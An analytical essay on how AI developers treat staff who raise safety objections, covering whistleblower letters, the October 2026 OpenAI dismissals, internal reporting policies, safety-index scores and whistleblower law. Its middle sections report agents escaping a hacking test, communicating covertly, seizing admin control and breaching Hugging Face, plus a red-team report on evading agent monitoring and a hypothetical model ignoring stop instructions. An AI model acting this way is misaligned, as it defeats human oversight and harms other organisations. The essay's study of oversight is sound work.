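In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks their companies were creating, and asked the companies to stop punishing criticism. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The criticism is reasonable, but the lack of detail is weak evidence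 that the concerns themselves were vague, since strict contracts could also explain it.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He also thought that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Several other safety researchers had left by then, and Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his worries, but he said he could not speak for all of them.

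### Two cases from early 2026

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises the report, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false". Both sides agree that she opposed the plan and that OpenAI then dismissed her, but this doesn't establish why it did so. OpenAI could have dismissed her for mistreating a colleague, or it could have used the allegation as a pretext for removing someone who objected to the plan.

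The other case became public because of a mass shooting in Canada. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reports that about a dozen employees flagged the violent ChatGPT conversations of a user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months before the attack. They debated whether the company should alert the Canadian authorities, and management decided against it to protect the user's privacy.

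This is probably the top-right case in the table of right and wrong objections, but it is hard to judge the managers without knowing how many similar requests they had turned down. If employees flagged 1,000 violent users in a year and one of them later attacked someone, a manager who never called the police would be right 999 times. Reporters would write about the remaining case, with good reason, and readers would assume that the warning had stood out at the time.

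### Before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Without being told to, they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Together they outline what employees saw and decided.

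| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online when they were not allowed to. | OpenAI has not said whom the team told, if anyone. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
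| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. | They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents' activity, and they connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face. | They began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face. |

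Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI has not said that anyone objected, so it is not clear that this was a case of an ignored objection. The team that noticed the agents in May may have reported it and got no answer. They may have assumed that it was the security department's job, as participants did in some of the experiments on troubled software projects. Or they may not have thought it important, in which case nobody knowingly held back a concern.

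OpenAI's technical report offers part of an explanation. The agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the existing categories of safety and security incidents, and understanding it took people from several specialist teams. When an agent breaks a rule to finish a task, a security engineer may think of an intruder, while a researcher may think of cheating, which is common in training and which the company was constantly working to correct. Vaughan's account of Challenger suggests a less comfortable possibility, that people had seen so much minor cheating that a worse kind did not stand out.

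The on-call staff knew more on 27 June than the team had in May, because they had linked the alert to both the test and the message board. They may have had a sensible reason to let the test continue, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and some odd network activity could look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI has not published their reasons or said who accepted their advice. Stopping an internal test would also have been much less disruptive than calling off a shuttle launch, so it is fair to ask what evidence the staff would have needed to recommend stopping the test.

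The information then seems not to have reached the company's leaders. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight or nine days later it was still not apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, wrote in August that they had not known about the agents' covert communication at that point, and that the investigation was working from a very different theory. Similarly, the night before the Challenger launch, engineers' objections did not reach the top NASA officials who decided to launch.

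OpenAI's technical report and the summary it published the same day differ slightly on whether anyone made a mistake. The report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should". Two outside organisations also investigated, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their 91 pages therefore cover the agents' behaviour in detail but not the decisions employees had made in May and June, which OpenAI said it was still reviewing.

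One change OpenAI has since made addresses the problem Boisjoly had. When the most severe kind of alert comes in, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, so nobody has to prove that the agents are dangerous. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The rule will produce many needless pauses even if it works as intended. With ten severe alerts a week, of which one in 50 is real, staff would see 490 false alarms and 10 real ones in 50 weeks. If they could rule out four-fifths of the false alarms within half an hour, they would still pause 108 runs, 98 of them needlessly. About nine in ten pauses would look like a mistake the next day. Whether staff keep following the rule will depend a good deal on whether researchers who lose a day's work blame the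 person who pressed the button.

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

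The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company and moved to work on self-improving AI. The company had also merged its safety work back into research that July, and its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left.

TNW fairly describes the case for the change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems sooner. The argument against it is that no single team can now see every risk or be held to account for the overall judgement. The specialists' independence depends heavily on who sets their pay and ratings, which the published accounts leave unclear. If Jain does, they are somewhat independent of the teams whose models they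 assess, but if the heads of those teams do, the specialists are in much the same position as Boeing's delegated engineers.

TNW also reports that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT ahead of a stock market listing, and that repeated reorganisations had frustrated employees. This is evidence of commercial pressure, but it does not show that managers applied that pressure to safety staff. The most direct complaints that products came before safety are from people who had already left, such as Leike, or been dismissed.

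### Objecting together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories.

The letter shows how widespread the worry is, but it is a poor test of whether these companies tolerate an inconvenient objection. Signing with a thousand others is much safer than objecting alone, because dissenters face less rejection when there are more of them, and no company could easily dismiss so many researchers. The signatories were also asking the government to act, not telling a manager that a particular model should not be released. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown,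 and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, so an employee who signed in July soon had the boss's agreement.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, and two colleagues who still worked there publicly agreed with him. The colleagues took a different kind of risk, because Anthropic still decides their pay and their next projects. Their treatment over the next year or two will be better evidence of how the company treats critics than his resignation is, although if they do well, probably no one will write about it.

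### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. A week later the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and each gave a short explanation on social media. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account.

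| Person | Work at OpenAI | Their own account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was METR's technical contact | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and had not removed it when she asked. |
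| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. |

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. After the letter appeared, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026),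 it also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke, or how. They deny leaking the concerns that The Information reported on 1 September about whether the company could monitor its new Astra model. They also deny acting improperly in their dealings with METR. People inside OpenAI had apparently been discussing both possibilities. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

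Korbak's account and the company's may both be partly true. OpenAI does not connect the dismissals with METR, while Korbak says that "talking to METR was my job". He could have been right to talk to METR and still have sent it something the company had not agreed to share. A liaison has to decide what to disclose many times a week, often quickly, so anyone who searched a few months of a liaison's messages would probably find at least one doubtful decision. They would find much less in the messages of an engineer who never dealt with outsiders.

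This makes it difficult to draw conclusions from the number of safety staff dismissed over confidentiality breaches. Suppose an AI company has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 have broken a confidentiality rule at some point because they work with outside evaluators, and 900 other employees, of whom 45 have. If the company dismisses one in 15 of the rule-breakers, regardless of what they work on, two safety staff and three others lose their jobs. Safety staff are then dismissed at six times the rate of other employees, and reporters will probably hear only about the two safety staff. Google's stated reason for dismissing Mitchell was similar to OpenAI's for dismissing Aschenbrenner. The repetition is suspicious, but one would expect it whether companies use these rules to get rid of critics or critics break them more often.

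The public has not seen the evidence that would help separate the two. OpenAI could show an independent reviewer what the three had shared, how it had treated other employees who did the same, and what had led it to start looking. In Wang's case, the reviewer could also check whether she had asked for her access to be removed and whether other staff had kept access they no longer needed.

The dismissals may affect other employees whatever the reason for them. The three wrote that people still at the company were "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. But people learn what is safe from how a company treats their colleagues, and they can imagine the worst when the public reason is vague. A company may have good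 legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but doing so will deter some employees who have done nothing wrong from raising concerns.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access to run the tests. OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing these unwelcome findings, but that doesn't show METR will have the same access next year, because the two organisations may well have agreed on the tests before the dismissals.

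### Delays for safety and critics who stayed

Some events suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a major part of its training, for two weeks according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and the company said the work on safeguards had come at significant cost. The Decoder reports that many teams put other work aside to improve how OpenAI prevents and detects such incidents.

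Managers had strong reasons to do this whatever their staff thought, because the company's models had attacked another business and state attorneys general were asking the company to preserve documents. Staff can get a two-week delay much more easily after an accident than before one.

Anthropic's delay in November is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. He announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That estimate does not measure how much a company will give up for safety,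 and six weeks is a substantial loss in a race between companies.

Neither company has said whether an employee asked for the delay. If safety staff at Anthropic persuaded the company to wait six weeks, this would be one of the few public examples of an AI developer heeding an objection. If the delay was Amodei's own idea, we learn something about his priorities but little about how he treats people who disagree with him.

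Some critics have also kept their jobs. The Decoder quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote publicly that the company, like everyone else, was "not where we want and need to be". He was replying to a colleague, Aidan Clark, who had said that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The company itself was calling the incident a warning shot at the time, so neither was contradicting it. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter by name while working at Google DeepMind and went on leading research there, though he explained at the time that he had nothing to warn about at his own employer. All three cases show that staff can discuss risks openly, but none of them involved asking a manager to stop something.

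### Which cases become public

AIWI has compiled the largest collection of such cases. Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026) describes 22 cases, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. Fewer than 22 involve frontier AI developers, because the collection covers technology companies in general. It includes Frances Haugen, who disclosed documents from Facebook, and a person whose reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles.

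In most of the cases, people raised the concern inside the company before going outside, as whistleblowers elsewhere usually do. AIWI found that every case had some effect on the company, such as more scrutiny from regulators or a change to a product, and that many of the whistleblowers went on to found non-profit organisations or kept working in the field. Both findings are partly due to selection, because a report that changed nothing would be hard to discover, and someone who now runs a non-profit is easier to find than someone who left the industry. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, so the accounts are one party's evidence.

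The anonymous cases help correct the impression left by headlines about named people. They involved anything from a single source to more than 30 people, and by AIWI's account several had serious consequences, including a change to one of Meta's internal policies. But companies are getting better at finding sources. According to AIWI, OpenAI tried to trace a leak by building a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents and compare them with published articles. Such a tool makes it easy to search everybody's files, or to search one person's files for any broken rule. A company that used it in the second way would have an accurate reason for dismissing almost anyone.

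Even a complete list of the disputes that reached the press would leave out the objections that managers acted on without a dispute. A developer that received 300 objections in a year and acted on 290 could produce the same three news stories as one that acted on only ten. The stories also would not show how many of the objections were mistaken.

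## Published policies and laws covering AI developers' staff

Suppose the pump engineer moves to OpenAI and joins a team that tests new models. Four days before a release, she finds that in 2 of 400 test runs the model kept working after a user told it to stop. Once again she does not know why, and the test may be faulty. She asks for a two-week delay and her manager refuses. Her options, and her protection if she uses them, depend on OpenAI's published policies and the law where she works.

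### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers reports of misconduct, mainly breaches of the law or company policy, and reports of "AI safety concerns". These are any good-faith concerns that the company's products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in launch processes, weak safeguards and new risks from new capabilities. The two test runs qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the matter deserves more attention, so she is still protected if the test turns out to be faulty.

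OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, because judging a concern takes a lot of context. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance department or use the Integrity Line, where they can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Target of 2 business days | No stated time |
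| What Compliance and others do | Investigate whether someone broke the law or a policy | Review whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| News of the outcome | Normally an update within 30 days | When the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some reports, 30 to 45 days after the case closes | None stated |

After reviewing a safety concern, Compliance at OpenAI may conclude that the release is a business decision that the right people have already made. It may also take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The review therefore mainly examines how the company reached its decision, and only indirectly whether the model is safe. There is a case for this, since a company that reopened every decision whenever someone disagreed would release very little. But managers can consult everyone they should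 and still be wrong, as the managers who approved the Challenger launch were. OpenAI also does not promise to hold a release during the review, so the model could be public before anyone has read the employee's report.

In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action against someone for using the policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler acts such as deliberately isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

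Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an employee who expected a poor rating could protect herself by reporting a concern the week before. But ratings are also where an objector is most vulnerable. In Burris's experiment, people rated an employee who challenged them as a poorer performer, and they may well have been sincere. A manager can honestly believe that an engineer is difficult to work with, even when the only reason for that belief is her objection.

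OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that negative reviews can count as retaliation and that its policy covers them. A manager therefore may not give an employee a bad review for raising a safety objection. Applying that rule requires someone to find out why the manager gave the review. OpenAI could ask a person outside the employee's reporting line to compare the rating with earlier ones, but it does not describe any such check.

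OpenAI staff can also go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. OpenAI names federal and state agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. In the same policy, OpenAI classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct that colleagues should report, and it publicly gave such disclosure as its reason for the October dismissals.

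AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind among frontier AI developers. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version, and found that the company had at least partly met eight. It found no right of appeal and no way for employees to take a concern directly to the board's committee. It was also unclear whether employees could enforce the policy's promises in court. American technology companies can generally dismiss employees for almost any lawful reason, an arrangement called "at will" employment, and a company policy may not change that.

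AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. If 90 of 100 whistleblowers do so and all 100 are equally likely to face retaliation, 90% of the cases will involve internal reports. AIWI has a better argument in a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers reports to the financial regulator, does not protect people who report only internally.

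### Scores for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares whistleblowing policies at nine developers. The institute scored 29 features from 0 to 10, such as whether a company acknowledges a report within seven days. It used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gave 0 where it found no information. The overall score appears to be the average of five category averages.

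| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

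Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The order of the top three means very little. Google DeepMind scored 9 for provisions specific to AI, although it scored 10 on all four features in that category. A 10 for the category would raise its overall score to about 5.8 and put it first. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy provides this and it had scored 10 for it in the winter. Full marks would have raised OpenAI's overall score to 5.6.

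The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company can score badly by keeping a good policy secret or score well by describing its policy generously. Google DeepMind has not published its policy, so its score depends heavily on what it told the institute, which says it cannot verify such claims. The institute asked companies whether they protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full" but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. It scored 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure.

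Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Staff can also ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic has a broader whistleblowing policy, but it is available only internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the institute that their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy.

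The main limitation of these scores is that they grade documents rather than companies' behaviour. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, yet the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

The institute covers conduct separately by listing reported cases, which a panel of outside experts considers along with the policies and each company's legal structure. For governance as a whole, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Anthropic had no publicly reported cases of retaliation, which could mean that it treats objectors well or that none of them has gone public. The institute stopped collecting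 evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and the October dismissals.

None of the 29 features covers whether objectors later get worse ratings or fewer promotions. The closest feature is monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation, and all nine companies scored 0 on it. They also all scored 0 for measuring results, such as how many people suffer retaliation after reporting a concern. Meta's score of 2 for checks comes entirely from staff training.

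AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* compares what seven developers have disclosed about their channels, and likewise reports wide variation in scope, protection and the independence of reviewers. AIWI also rates six developers on openness alone in AIWI's *AI Companies*, and found that none of them publishes outcomes. (Its table still shows OpenAI as the only one with a public policy, although Anthropic has since published one.)

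### What employees know and expect

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI developers and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's channels for reporting concerns. One said it felt uncomfortable to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", the kind of harm a manager can most easily present as performance management. A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report concerns.

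The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, which accompanies an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, describes a survey of staff at frontier AI companies. Most did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Because of such doubt, an engineer who sees two odd test runs may keep quiet even without fear of retaliation.

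These findings are only a rough guide. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The two quoted remarks also date from 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI's current policy.

AIWI and Coventry University have since designed a larger anonymous survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI was still inviting responses in June 2026 and has promised a report, but does not seem to have published one. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so the results may show how common distrust is but not where it is worst.

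The Future of Life Institute suggests that AI companies publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The companies would need to report safety staff's answers separately. If 95% of 900 other employees agree but only 30% of 100 safety staff do, the overall figure is still 88.5%, well above the 70% threshold.

At least one company has resisted publishing its policy. It sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for publication in 2025, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

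### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. According to LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), California's older Labor Code protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. But an employee who objects to releasing a model that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop may not be protected, because the release may be legal.

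California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since the beginning of 2026, goes further. It protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks if they report either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not break any law. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection would probably cover our engineer but not an accountant who overheard her concerns.

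She would still need reasonable grounds to think that her two test runs showed such a danger. The results might be an early sign that people could lose control of the model, or they might come from a bug in the test. A careful lawyer would probably advise her not to rely on the act.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise monthly updates, though the company may provide them in practice. Illinois has adopted similar protections.

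The act may help most when a company breaks its own rules. AIWI explained in a 2025 discussion of *Call on AI Companies*, its appeal to developers to publish their policies, that employees who reported a breach of a safety framework might have no legal protection. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so in California such a breach can now violate the law. This also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is hard to prove a breach of a rule with no number in it. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks rarely contain quantitative thresholds.

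In the European Union, whistleblower law covers violations of the AI Act from 2026. It does not cover dangers that break no law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious warning could be a violation. European staff may also have some protection if they go to the press. OpenAI's EU appendix lists the conditions, which include an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or a failure by the company or the authorities to act in time. There is no such provision for OpenAI's American staff.

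The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover much more. As introduced in 2025, it would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, according to AIWI, and does not appear to have done so since.

| Rule | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
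|---|---|
| California Labor Code | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic and the employee's job qualifies |
| EU whistleblower law | No, but a serious risk may involve a breach of the AI Act |
| Federal bill | Yes, but it is not law |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, but employees may be unable to enforce it |

OpenAI's policy fits the engineer's objection best, but it may be the hardest of these policies and laws to use in court. Where California law applies, it helps her if the company had several reasons for punishing her. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Even so, she would probably be making that argument a year or more after the bad review, and long after the release.

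### Who can stop a release

The developers' safety frameworks are more relevant to the release itself. The Future of Life Institute summarises who held power over releases as of June 2026.

| Developer | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, and the chief executive has the final word on whether the risk assessment is adequate. | The board and a separate trust receive the decision. They must approve it if it depends heavily on competitors posing greater risks. |
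| OpenAI | The company's leadership decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. | A committee of the board can reverse the decision. |
| Google DeepMind | The framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" but names no single decision-maker. | Several internal councils may review plans. |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer approves releases. | The board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases. |
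| xAI | The framework names nobody. | The framework names nobody. |

None of these frameworks clearly gives safety staff a stop authority that company leaders cannot override, though Anthropic's officer comes closest. OpenAI's board committee has real power on paper, but it can act only if it hears about the problem, and Compliance decides whether to pass on the engineer's concern.

Meta is developing a procedure that will send reports of dangers from its AI to the Chief AI Officer, among others. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe would then be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic avoids this by letting staff choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer go to a member of the board.

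Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now consider what competitors do, so if an objector asks her manager to follow the written rule, the manager may say it no longer applies.

Approval may also come late. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its latest model finished only after many OpenAI staff had started using it. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test, so a power that applies only to public releases would not have prevented it.

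It is harder to find out who manages the safety staff. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. At OpenAI, it is unclear who has set the safety specialists' pay and performance ratings since July's reorganisation. Researchers can use published pay figures to study the standing of banks' risk officers, but AI developers do not seem to publish similar figures.
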